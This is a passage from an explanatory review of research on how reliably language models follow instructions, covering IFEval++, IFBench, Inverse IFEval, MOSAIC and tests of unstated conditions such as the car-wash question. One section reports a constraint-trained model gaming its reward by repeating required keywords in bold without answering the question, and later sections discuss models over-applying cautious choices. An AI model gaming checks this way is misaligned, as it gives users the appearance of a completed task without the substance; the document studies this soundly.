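- **Distractor addition** adds a compatible requirement, such as plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The program still scores only the original requirements.
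- **Reconfiguration** changes the requirement itself, for example to around 450 words. If a prompt has nothing to adjust, as when it asks for JSON (a structured data format), the edit changes the task and keeps the format.

GPT-5-mini then checked each new prompt against the code that would score responses to it, and rejected prompts that were unclear or impossible. It missed three of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts in a test by Dong and colleagues. Each of the 541 cases had ten prompts, the original and three cousin prompts of each kind.

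A model gets credit for a case only if it passes all of its prompts. For k prompts, the score is

reliable@k = 𝕀(pass(y₁) + pass(y₂) + … + pass(yₖ) = k),

where pass(y) is 1 if the response y meets the requirements and 0 if it doesn't. The symbol 𝕀 stands for 1 if the equation in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A model that passes nine out of ten cousins therefore gets the same zero as a model that passes none. The benchmark reports the percentage of cases that score 1.

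Dong and colleagues tested 20 proprietary and 26 open models. For each group, the table shows the most reliable model and the model with the largest drop. The three middle columns give reliable@4, which covers the original prompt and its three cousin prompts of one kind.

| Model | Original prompt only | With rephrasings | With distractors | With reconfigurations | All ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
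| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 41.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 22.2 |

Qwen3-0.6B has the biggest drop, losing 61.8% of its starting score, or about 36 points. GPT-5 loses 18.3%, or 17.5 points.

Part of every drop comes from the scoring, because a model must pass all ten prompts to get credit. If every cousin prompt were as easy as the original and GPT-5's mistakes were independent, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time (0.959^10 ≈ 0.66). It passed all ten 78.4% of the time, which suggests that its mistakes cluster in the same cases.

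To measure the effect of the edits, Dong and colleagues also gave four open models the original prompt ten times, with some randomness in the responses. Llama-3.3-70B passed all ten repeats in 85.6% of cases and all ten cousins in 71.0%. The gap was 12 to 18 points for three smaller Qwen models. So the edits cause failures that repetition alone does not, although the added requirements also make some cousins harder.

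The difference between the rephrasing and reconfiguration columns is how much more performance drops when the request changes than when it is only reworded. This extra drop is 10.6 points for GPT-3.5-turbo-1106, 8.3 for Llama-3.3-70B and 7.2 for Qwen3-0.6B, but only 1.7 for GPT-5. At least on these prompts, GPT-5 handles a changed requirement almost as reliably as a reworded one.

### Which models drop less

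Newer models usually lose less than older ones from the same company. The score on all ten prompts rose from 27.9% for GPT-3.5-turbo-1106, released in late 2023, to 78.4% for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Size can't explain every gain of this kind. Llama-3.3-70B scored 71.0%, while its predecessor Llama-3.1-70B scored 57.1% with the same number of parameters, so the improvement must have come from something in the training.

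Larger models also tend to do better, with exceptions. Qwen3-14B was more reliable than Qwen3-32B, even though it scored lower on the original prompts. In general, accuracy on the original prompts did not fully predict reliability. Gemma-3-27B, for example, ranked 17th among the open models on IFEval but 7th on IFEval++. Dong and colleagues conclude that beyond a certain size, more parameters are not needed for high reliability.

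Reasoning models have become more reliable over time, but the best open model, Llama-3.3-70B, is not a reasoning model. Among the four models with adjustable reasoning effort, more effort usually raised scores, most clearly for GPT-5-mini, but it lowered Qwen3-32B's.

Dong and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026, but the newest models in it date from September 2025. Stronger models have come out since, and their performance may well drop less.

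### Three attempts at a remedy

The first remedy was to predict which prompts a model would fail to follow, so that a developer could choose better ones in advance. Dong and colleagues scored each prediction method by how often it ranked a prompt that the model followed above one that it didn't, where 0.5 is chance. The models' stated confidence scored 0.549 for Qwen3-8B and 0.518 for Qwen2.5-7B. A simple classifier that reads the model's internal state just before it responds scored about 0.76 for both, which is still too weak to rely on.

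They also tested whether perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a prompt's text is to the model, predicted success. It did so no better than chance (0.497 and 0.529). This is weak evidence against a simple version of template matching, in which models succeed by recognising familiar prompts and so should do better when perplexity is low. The evidence is weak because perplexity reflects how predictable the words are, not how closely a prompt resembles the instructions in the training data, and because all of these prompts are fairly ordinary.

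The training experiment suggests the opposite. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on either general instructions or about 6,600 additional variants of the IFEval prompts. Training on general instructions slightly lowered its score on all ten prompts, while training on the variants raised it from 34.8% to above 45%. The researchers had removed training prompts that matched the test exactly, but the rest were still variants of the same 541 originals. These results fit the broader-coverage explanation. DPO on the same prompts did worse than SFT, possibly because the rejected responses were poorly chosen.

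The most effective remedy was to have the model write several responses and let a program pick one that meets the requirements. Scores rose until about 12 responses per prompt. Qwen3-4B with three responses scored higher than Llama-3.3-70B with one. The method works because a program can count words or look for commas. The cookware shop's owner could not easily use it, because she has no program that can tell whether an answer about a lid serves her purpose.

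### Misreading the instruction or failing to carry it out

The improvement since 2021 doesn't favour either explanation. GPT-5 could be using the changed words as their writer intended, or it could have learned from many instructions with different numbers and formats in the same position. The remaining drop on edited prompts is better evidence for the second explanation, but only if those prompts aren't harder to carry out.

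Difficulty does seem to explain much of it. Dong and colleagues broke down six strong models' results by type of requirement. When the prompt asked for a title in a particular format, the average fell by only 3.1 points between single prompts and all ten. When the whole response had to be in capital letters, it fell from 79.7% to 38.7%. That instruction is easy to understand, but a long response offers many chances to slip. The size of the drop also varied for word counts, where GPT-5 fell from 96.0% to 88.0% and Qwen3-32B from 83.1% to 40.0%.

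The success of repeated attempts also suggests slips, because a model that misread an instruction would probably misread it each time. Requests for JSON are harder to explain this way, because GPT-5's score fell from 88.8% to 52.9% on them even though the format is not difficult for a model that writes software. The percentages suggest that only 17 cases asked for JSON, so a few faulty prompts could account for some of the fall.

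IFEval++ is also a weaker test of changed meaning than the negated instructions were. A 450-word blog post about sleep would satisfy both "at least 400 words" and "around 450 words", so a model could overlook the edit and still pass. The program doesn't check what the post says about sleep. A model can also follow a familiar kind of request with a new number without inferring why someone wants 450 words, which the prompts don't explain.

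The test also differs from the shop's situation, because the main results used each model's default system prompt or none at all. When Dong and colleagues added system prompts that described a persona for the model to serve, such as a finance manager, the score on all ten prompts fell by up to 8.2%. The effect varied between models, and one persona clearly lowered Qwen3-8B's score but had little or no effect on Llama-3.3-70B's. Telling the models that they were highly skilled at following instructions did not help.

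Some distractors fall outside IFEval's 25 kinds of requirement, but the program scores only those 25 kinds. IFEval has been public since 2023, so developers have had time to train on all of them. A model could pass every cousin because its training covered all 25 kinds, and still fail on a kind of requirement it was not trained on.

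## Instructions unlike those in training

Two newer benchmarks test models on requests unlike those in their training. IFBench uses types of requirements that are not in IFEval, and Inverse IFEval uses requests that go against habits models learn in fine-tuning.

### How a program checks and rewards compliance

IFEval, from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), uses constraints that a program can check, because human graders are slow and expensive and a model used as a grader may be wrong. For example, a program can test "use exactly three bullet points" by counting the lines that start with a bullet marker. IFEval leaves out requests like "write in a funny tone" because people disagree about what is funny.

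IFEval scores each response in two ways. Strict scoring checks the response as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks versions without the first line, without the last line or without bold and italic markers, and the response passes if any version does. Suppose the shop owner asks for a product description entirely in lower case, and the assistant opens with "Sure, here it is:" on its own line. The response fails strict scoring because of the capital S but passes loose scoring. Loose scoring can also pass a response that broke the rule, such as one that is a line too long. In 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring.

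The same programs can train a model. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, attached up to six constraints to ordinary requests and had the model write 16 responses to each. A program gave every response a reward,

reward = r₁m₁w₁ + r₂m₂w₂ + … + rₙmₙwₙ,

where r is the program's verdict on one constraint, and m and w are numbers that let the developer make some constraints count for more. Suppose a prompt asks for three bullet points and no commas, and each is worth one point. A response that meets both earns 2 and a response that meets neither earns 0. If the 16 responses average 0.75, training makes those that earned 1 or 2 more likely and those that earned 0 less likely. This method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It needs no example of a good response, so a developer can practise a model on any constraint that a program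 can check.

### Constraints held out of training

IFBench consists of 300 prompts with 58 kinds of constraint that are not in IFEval. One requires two statements for every question, another requires every word's length to be a prime number, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. Pyatkin and colleagues added the constraints to requests from real, previously unreleased chatbot conversations, and annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. When the benchmark came out in July 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

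The researchers also wrote 29 other kinds of constraint for training and combined them with IFEval's 25 kinds. A model trained on the mixture had therefore practised every kind of constraint in IFEval and, in principle, none of those in IFBench. The table shows results for several small models, as percentages. Developers built Tülu 3 8B from the Llama 3.1 8B base model through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning.

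| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 52.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT and DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 55.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B as released | 82.4 | 28.9 | 53.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT, DPO and constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base after constraint training | 88.2 | 54.1 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base after constraint training | 87.8 | 53.7 | 34.1 |

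The usual stages of post-training raised both of Tülu's scores but left the gap between them about the same. Training on IFEval's own constraints may be part of the reason. Pyatkin and colleagues note that the developers of one model, Nemotron-4 340B, described making training data from IFEval's list.

Training on more kinds of constraint helped Tülu follow kinds it had not been trained on. Its IFBench score rose by 19 points, and its score on constraints about individual words rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Matching a fixed list of templates would not produce this improvement. However, the model still did far worse on the new constraints than on the familiar ones.

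Some of the new constraints also closely resemble those used in training. Both the training list and IFBench include an instruction, worded almost identically, to put a given keyword in a particular position in a particular sentence. Both also include instructions to copy part of the prompt, which differ only in whether the model has to count characters or words. Some of the 19 points may therefore come from training on constraints similar to those in the test.

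The two base models did better on IFBench than the models that had already gone through SFT and DPO, although they did no better on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues credit reasoning, because they trained the base models to reason before answering. Another possibility is that SFT and DPO had already taught the other models habits that were hard to change. The base models differed from the others in both respects, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The base models' narrow training also left them weak at other tasks, and the Qwen model solved only 15% of the problems on a test of school mathematics.

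In other experiments, the model did worse on IFEval when the limits in training differed from those in the test (for example, 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test) than when they matched. A person who can keep to 30 sentences doesn't need separate practice at keeping to 15. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the matching range, and often better. Removing all length constraints or all keyword constraints from training noticeably lowered the IFEval score, but removing all letter case constraints or all format constraints barely changed it.

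The constraint training also produced some responses that met the stated requirements but did not do the task. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted text. A trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never answered the question. Adding a second reward for generally good answers reduced this problem, but it also removed much of the improvement on new constraints, and the model scored only 30% on IFBench.

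### Scores since 2025

The best scores on IFBench have risen a lot since its release. Price Per Token, which collects results from the testing company Artificial Analysis, listed Qwen3.5-397B highest on 15 March 2026, at 78.8%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2-Codex were within about a point. The average over 210 models was 45.8%. Models released since March may do better.

The gap between familiar and new constraints has also narrowed. LLM Stats lists the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 at 95.0% on IFEval and 76.5% on IFBench, a gap of 18.5 points, compared with 53.5 for Tülu 3 8B.

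This looks like progress towards handling new instructions, but IFBench and its training constraints are public, so developers may have trained newer models on them. Ai2, the institute behind the benchmark, says Artificial Analysis added IFBench to the index it uses to rank models, which gives developers a reason to train on constraints like these.

The two Qwen3.5 models are more useful for separating size from training. The 397-billion-parameter version and the 27-billion one both score 76.5% on the leaderboard, so if they went through similar post-training, size didn't help. But the larger model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one input, so by that measure it is the smaller of the two.

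### Requests that go against habit

A request can also be unfamiliar because training taught the model to do the opposite. The example responses in SFT data are usually accurate and neatly laid out. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) lists the conventions in such data and reverses them to get eight types of request. Its benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Language models grade the answers, and using the best grader for each type gave 98% accuracy against human verdicts.

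The table describes the eight types and gives the English scores, out of 100, for o3, Claude 4 Opus with thinking on, and two versions of Qwen3-235B.

| Type | What the prompt contains | o3 | Claude 4 Opus | Qwen3, thinking | Qwen3, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | A question with a mistake in it, such as no correct option | 57 | 30 | 6 | 35 |
| Intentional textual flaws | A request for a set number of typos or errors | 88 | 84 | 57 | 36 |
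| Code without comments | A request for working code with no explanatory notes | 83 | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | A request for, say, ten tips without lists or paragraphs | 68 | 47 | 58 | 22 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | Easy questions, some of which the model must get wrong | 79 | 90 | 58 | 22 |
| Instructional induction | A textbook problem altered so that the usual method is irrelevant | 71 | 62 | 40 | 47 |
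| Mid-turn instruction modification | Instructions that the same prompt later cancels or changes | 85 | 61 | 65 | 59 |
| Counterfactual answering | A passage with false facts, and an order to answer only from it | 82 | 85 | 69 | 52 |
| Overall | | 76 | 67 | 54 | 40 |

One of the question-correction prompts says that a cup full of water weighs 150 grams, and that it weighs 100 grams after someone pours out two thirds of the water. It asks how much the empty cup weighs. Two thirds of the water weighs 50 grams, so all of it weighs 75 grams and so does the cup. The options are 25, 35, 45 and 55. Claude 4 Opus worked out 75, noticed that it wasn't among the options, and chose 45 as a reasonable middle value. It understood the problem but misjudged what the person would want to know, which is that the question has a mistake in it. Of the eight types, question correction comes closest to testing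 whether models infer purpose, and models did worst on it.

The highest overall scores in English were 75.7 for o3, 74.7 for o3-mini and 73.7 for GPT-5. All three are 2025 reasoning models. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 50.3. In the Qwen3 family, increasing the size from 30 billion to 235 billion parameters raised the score from 49 to 54 with thinking and from 30 to 40 without it, and the gains in Chinese were larger. But o3-mini scored only one point below o3, so a smaller model can do about as well with the right training.

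Thinking made a bigger difference than size. It raised Qwen3-235B's score from 40 to 54 in English and from 43 to 71 in Chinese. Doubao-Seed-1.6, which can switch thinking on and off, also did best with it on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that thinking gives a model room to interpret an odd request, draft an answer and catch its own mistakes. The exception was question correction, on which both sizes of Qwen3 scored lower with thinking than without, in both languages. As Claude did, they may have found the answer missing and reasoned their way to the nearest option.

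Models have made progress at giving wrong answers on request. Among the GPT-3 models that Jang and colleagues tested in 2022, larger models did worse at this. Here, the larger Qwen3 models did slightly better than the smaller ones, and Claude 4 Opus scored 90. Performance is still uneven, though. The open model GPT-OSS-120B had the best English score of any model on question correction, at 66, but scored only 33 on deliberately incorrect answers.

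Zhang and colleagues conclude that models show "cognitive inertia", meaning that patterns learned in post-training persist even when an instruction rules them out. This is close to template matching. They also found that good results on IFEval don't guarantee good results on their own benchmark, Inverse IFEval. Among the models they compared, Qwen3-235B without thinking ranked fifth on IFEval and at least eight places lower on Inverse IFEval.

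They are optimistic about a remedy, because models did much better when they could try again. When five models wrote 32 answers to each question and only the best one counted, four of them scored about 90 or more. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the tasks are within the models' ability and that suitable post-training would probably bring large gains. But the bar is low. A model that gets a question right only 7% of the time will get it right at least once in 32 independent attempts with probability

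1 − 0.93^32 ≈ 0.90.

The result shows that the models can sometimes produce the right answer, but it is little evidence of how readily they do so. If post-training on such requests closes the gap, that will be another case of broader coverage.

### One ability or several

Two other studies suggest that following instructions is not a single ability that a model can have more or less of, which makes these results harder to interpret.

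In *When Models Can't Follow*, Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025) gave 20 short prompts to 256 models and found an overall pass rate of 43.7%. The rate ranged from 12.0% for manipulating strings of letters to 66.9% for tasks they call constraint compliance, and larger models weren't consistently better. Only 7.8% of the models could take the first five letters of "Richard", reverse them, put them in brackets and add ":OK". The instruction is clear, and the models probably failed because they process text in chunks rather than letter by letter.

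However, half of the study's prompts only ask the model to copy out a given text, and a ten-second limit on each response probably hurt slower models, including those that reason at length. The study also reports the pass rate for one test as 5.5% in one place and 14.8% in another. These problems make it weak evidence about which models are best, though it is still good evidence that results vary by task.

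Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a setting closer to the shop's in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*. Their benchmark, MOSAIC, puts 1 to 20 constraints in a system prompt for writing tasks such as marketing emails and answers to customers' frequent questions. There are 21 kinds of constraint, chosen to resemble what a business might want. When asked to put the body text into dashed lists, Llama-3.1-8B did so 97% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 66% and an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 only 7%. Claude did better than Llama at avoiding certain keywords. Llama-3.3-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, but their scores differed by at most 5.5 points on each of the 21 kinds.

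All the models scored nearly 100% on constraints such as avoiding contradictions and having a clear purpose. Those scores are weak evidence of compliance, because a competent email would meet these requirements even if nobody had asked for them. A response also needed only about half marks from the grader, a small language model, to pass.

MOSAIC also measures the effect of the number of constraints. *IFEval* prompts usually contain three or fewer, and *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) argues that this is too few to show how performance breaks down. In that paper's results, failures accumulate with each constraint rather than coming from interference between particular pairs. A model that follows each constraint 95% of the time would then meet all of twenty constraints only 36% of the time, even if it understands every one.

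MOSAIC suggests that failures do not simply add up as constraints are added. If they did, the share of constraints that a response met would stay level, but Purpura and colleagues found that it dropped for nearly all the models once there were more than 15. Some pairs of constraints were hard to satisfy together, such as a target for easy reading and a list of required keywords. The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models were better at following constraints near the start of the list, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral were better at following those near the end. The shop owner's ban on competitors' products might therefore work in one place in her system prompt and fail in another, however well the model understands its purpose.

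### Odd requests and hard requests

People also do worse on odd requests. Few people could write a paragraph using only words with a prime number of letters without several attempts, however well they understood the instruction. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included difficult constraints in IFBench, so the gap between scores on IFEval and IFBench partly reflects difficulty. Zhang and colleagues compare their benchmark to an IQ test, which also gives people problems they haven't practised. Neither paper's main results include human scores, so it is hard to know how large a gap to expect from people.

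There is some evidence that difficulty accounts for a large part of the gap between familiar and new constraints on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues also tested models on a version in which the model starts with a finished answer and only has to rewrite it to meet the constraint. After constraint training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9% on new constraints when it had to answer and comply at the same time, but 71.7% when it only had to rewrite. On familiar constraints, it scored 89.1% in the usual setting and 85.2% when rewriting. A model that didn't understand the new constraints shouldn't have gained so much from starting with an answer. But the version trained directly from the base model showed no such gain, so this may not hold in general.

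The reply is less convincing for Inverse IFEval. Most people can give ten tips without a numbered list, or get an easy question wrong on purpose. People have habits too, and a cook who has salted her pasta water for twenty years may salt it again after a guest asks her not to, but she would usually notice, and she wouldn't do it half the time. Task difficulty is not a good explanation for Claude 4 Opus scoring 47 on a request for unusual formatting.

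A clearer sign of a qualitative shift would be a gap between scores on familiar and new instructions that closes as models get larger, without training on the new ones. Suppose three sizes of a model score 60, 75 and 90 on familiar instructions. If they score 30, 45 and 60 on new ones, the larger models are better on both but depend on familiarity as much as the smallest. If they score 30, 60 and 88, the largest model barely depends on familiarity.

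Such a result would count only if the models of different sizes shared the same training data and none of them could have trained on the new instructions, which in practice means writing those instructions after the models are finished. Scores on the familiar instructions should stay well below 100, to leave room for a gap. The two sets of instructions should also be equally hard. One way to check is to train a copy of each model on the new instructions. Any gap that remains is due to difficulty.

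None of the experiments above meets these conditions. The Tülu comparison changes the training and keeps the size fixed. The Qwen3.5 models differ in size but got the same score, and their training data is not public. Larger Qwen3 models scored higher on Inverse IFEval, but without a matched set of familiar instructions, the results don't show whether the gap closed.

Even if the gap closed, we still wouldn't know whether the model infers purposes. An instruction to write every third word in French has no purpose to infer, so a model could become excellent at IFBench by following strange instructions literally. The shop's rule against mentioning the copper range before noon is just as strange, but it has a reason, and an assistant that followed it literally would refuse to explain how to return a copper saucepan.

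## Conditions that nobody states

The question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away began with a Mastodon user. He asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four told him to walk, according to Jo (2026) in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. The company Opper AI then put the question to 53 models. Li and colleagues report that only five gave the right answer on every trial.

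Bringing the car is an unstated condition, a requirement for reaching the goal that the instruction leaves out. The requirements in IFBench were strange, but they were always written in the prompts. To answer "drive" for the right reason, a model has to work out an unwritten requirement from the goal, which is much closer to purpose inference. The cookware shop's assistant would need the same skill if a customer with a loose pan handle asked whether to phone the repair counter or visit it. She has to visit because the pan has to be there for the repair, even if the system prompt recommends the phone line for quick questions.

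To catch models that simply favour driving, Li and colleagues compared questions where the condition holds with questions where it doesn't.

### How distance competes with the condition

They started with seven open models, whose probabilities a researcher can read directly. They gave each model the question, added "Final:" as if the model had begun its answer, and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. The score is

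s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

The model leans towards walking when the score is positive and towards driving when it is negative. The logarithms are natural, so a score of 2.3 means that "walk" is about ten times as probable as "drive".

Li and colleagues then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 km, both for the car-wash question and for a question about walking or driving to a coffee shop. The answer to the coffee question should depend on distance, but the answer to the car-wash question is "drive" at every distance. If the condition determined a model's answers, its car-wash scores would form a flat line below zero.

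| Model | Score at 10 m, coffee shop | Score at 10 m, car wash | Distance at which it first favours driving to the coffee shop | Distance at which it first favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.8 | 11.8 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.1 | 2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
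| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

No model's car-wash curve was flat. Each had much the same shape as that model's coffee curve but sat lower, by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 points depending on the model. For Qwen3-32B at 10 metres, the errand lowers the score from 8.4 to 4.9, which still makes "walk" over a hundred times as probable as "drive". The model switches to "drive" only when the car wash is 2 km away, compared with 5 km for coffee. In effect, the condition works like some extra distance. It makes driving more likely, but the answer still depends on how far away the car wash is.

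GPT-OSS-120B answered the car-wash question correctly in all six of Li and colleagues' phrasings at the original distance of 100 metres. But its preference for walking also falls with distance, and it is so weak to begin with, even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, that a small shift is enough to make the model favour driving. Testing it on the viral question alone would therefore have given the misleading impression that it had taken into account the need to bring the car.

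Larger models did not consistently do better. The average scores on the car-wash question at 100 metres were 13.8, 4.7, 12.0 and 5.9 for the 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen3, and all four recommended walking. The 8B model switched to driving at 200 metres, and the 32B model switched at 2,000 metres.

A flat line is a demanding standard, because a model whose curve slopes but stays below zero still answers correctly at every distance. This happened in two further tests with six of the models. One varied the price charged by a cheaper business that couldn't provide the service, and the other varied the distance somebody had to carry a heavy purchase. The curves again shared a shape, but the condition had a strong enough effect that five of the six models were right at every price and four at every distance.

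The models also wrote no reasoning before the word that Li and colleagues measured, so the scores reflect only their immediate answers. One of the two extra scenarios, which asks whether to walk or drive to a tyre shop to replace a flat tyre, is doubtful too. Li and colleagues count "drive" as correct, but their own list of unstated conditions gives driving on a flat tyre as an example of a plan that won't work. The six models that failed the car-wash question would still do badly without that scenario, since they got only 9 of 108 prompts right across the three scenarios, and six of those nine were about the tyre.

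### Which conditions models miss

The car wash problem is a single question, so Li and colleagues also built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), which has 500 everyday questions. Each question gives an obvious reason to choose one option, such as that it is close, quick or cheap, but an unstated condition rules that option out. Fourteen models answered each question ten times, and Qwen3-32B graded the answers. Two human annotators agreed with its grades 89.7% of the time on a sample of 300.

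On the 142 basic questions where the condition applies, the models averaged 84.2%. Their mistakes were concentrated in one of the five kinds of condition.

| Kind of condition | Example of a plan that breaks it | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Going to the car wash without the car | 61.5 |
| Procedural | Going to a shop when it is closed | 81.7 |
| Scope | Taking a tyre to a petrol station for repair | 83.9 |
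| Capability | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0 |
| Validity | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3 |

Presence conditions were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.1% of them right, while GPT-5.4 got 60.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 60.0% and Llama 4 Scout got 29.4%. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that had favored driving to the car wash in the distance test, scored 31.7%, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B scored 41.7%. In the Qwen3 family, the larger model did better, with 54.4% for the 32B model and 42.8% for the 14B model.

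It is unclear why presence is so hard for models. One possibility, which Li and colleagues didn't test, is that people often write about sofas being heavy and shops being closed, but hardly ever write that you have to bring the car to the car wash. If so, models do well on the conditions their training text mentions and badly on those too obvious to mention, as we would expect from broader coverage.

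They did test how much the strength of the misleading detail matters, by writing strong, medium and weak versions of it for 19 scenarios (for the car wash, 50 metres, a ten-minute walk and two miles). Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong versions, 76.1% with the medium and 84.3% with the weak. This agrees with the distance curves, although the models here wrote full answers.

Tang (2026) found the same weakness with *BrainBench*, a set of 100 short brainteasers of 20 kinds. One asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore to have a boat repaired. This kind was one of the two hardest for the eight models, which averaged 40% on it, and GPT-4o got every such question wrong. There are only five of these questions, and the paper gives inconsistent numbers of runs per question, so the exact figure means little.

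The overall scores are more useful for comparing model generations. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o Mini both scored 39.7%, but GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the test, scored 74.3%, six points below the best. Scores differed much more between generations than between model sizes within a generation. The improvement could come from inferring purpose or from matching familiar patterns, since newer models have better training methods and more brainteasers in their training data.

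### Pairs that differ by one fact

HOB also includes 141 questions with the condition removed, such as one about picking up a gift card at the car wash. Average accuracy on these was lower, at 73.9%, which suggests that some models choose the cautious option by default. But the rewritten questions differed from the originals by about ten words on average, so something other than removing the condition could have caused the drop.

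Li and colleagues therefore wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of questions that differ by one fact. In one pair, a couch, which is too heavy to carry, is replaced with a lamp. Five people from a pool of 22 trained annotators judged each version. At least four of the five had to prefer the same action, and the changed fact had to reverse their preference. The researchers fixed the questions and the main analysis before they ran the ten models. Each model chose between two labelled options seven times per question.

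The measure they use is selectivity, the degree to which a model applies a condition when it holds and drops it when it doesn't:

S = p(condition holds) − p(condition removed),

where p is the chance that the model chooses the cautious action, the one that respects the condition. A model that always chooses the cautious action scores 1 − 1 = 0. A model that never chooses it also scores 0, and so does one that tosses a coin. A perfect score is 1.

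Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious action every time the condition held and 18% of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. GPT-5.4's selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The table lists the other models and the human raters. Li and colleagues calculated selectivity before rounding, so a few values differ by 0.01 from the result of subtracting the other columns.

| | Cautious choice, condition holds | Cautious choice, condition removed | Selectivity |
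|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

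The best models do well here. Changing a word or two reversed Claude Opus 4.6's usual choice in 81 of the 100 pairs, which a fixed preference for one kind of answer could not produce. In the other 19 pairs, it stayed with the cautious action, an error called over-application, which means acting as if a condition applied when it doesn't. Llama 4 Scout made this mistake in 39 pairs and missed the condition in 19.

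Newer models were not consistently more selective. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, was far more selective than GPT-5.4, which came out more than a year later.

Models again missed presence conditions most often. Averaged over the ten models, the chance of a cautious choice when the condition held was 0.73 for presence and 0.92 or more for each of the other kinds. The models recommended driving across the street to have new tyres put on a car only 46% of the time. But the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were right on every presence question. Over-application did not depend much on the kind of condition.

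### Why one-sided accuracy flatters a model

Most tests of unstated conditions include only questions where the condition holds, so they never catch a model that applies one too often. To see what this hides, Li and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on those questions with its average accuracy over both versions. The difference between the two is

½ × (over-application rate − rate of missed conditions).

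GPT-5.4 over-applied conditions 30.6% of the time and missed them 8.4% of the time, so its one-sided score is too high by half the difference, or 11.1 points. The score would be too low for a model that missed conditions more often than it over-applied them. All ten models over-applied conditions more often than they missed them, so their one-sided scores are all too high, by 4.3 to 11.1 points.

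Switching from the one-sided score to the paired one also changed the models' order. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first to fourth, and DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second.

Grading answers with another model can also reward too much caution. When Li and colleagues gave their grader, GPT-5.4, a description of the condition, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to questions where the condition had been removed. Without the description, it agreed with the answer key every time.

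How serious over-application is remains debatable. Driving to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, but walking to the car wash makes the whole trip pointless, so an unsure model has a reason to recommend driving. Selectivity counts the two mistakes equally. Li and colleagues left out questions for which their raters found both actions acceptable, but a preference for walking doesn't make driving a serious error. For an operator, which mistake is worse depends on the rule. Refusing the lid question loses a sale, which may be worse than one conversation about a competitor's prices.

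Models tested in July 2026 may have seen the viral question and its answer in training, which would raise their scores on similar questions where the condition holds. Learning only to say "drive" would not raise selectivity, because the models would also say it when the condition was gone. But a model that had read the explanations could have learned a more general lesson about cars and car washes, which could raise its selectivity.

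The forced choice between two options prevents a model from asking a question or answering "drive, unless you only want a gift card", as it could when giving real advice.

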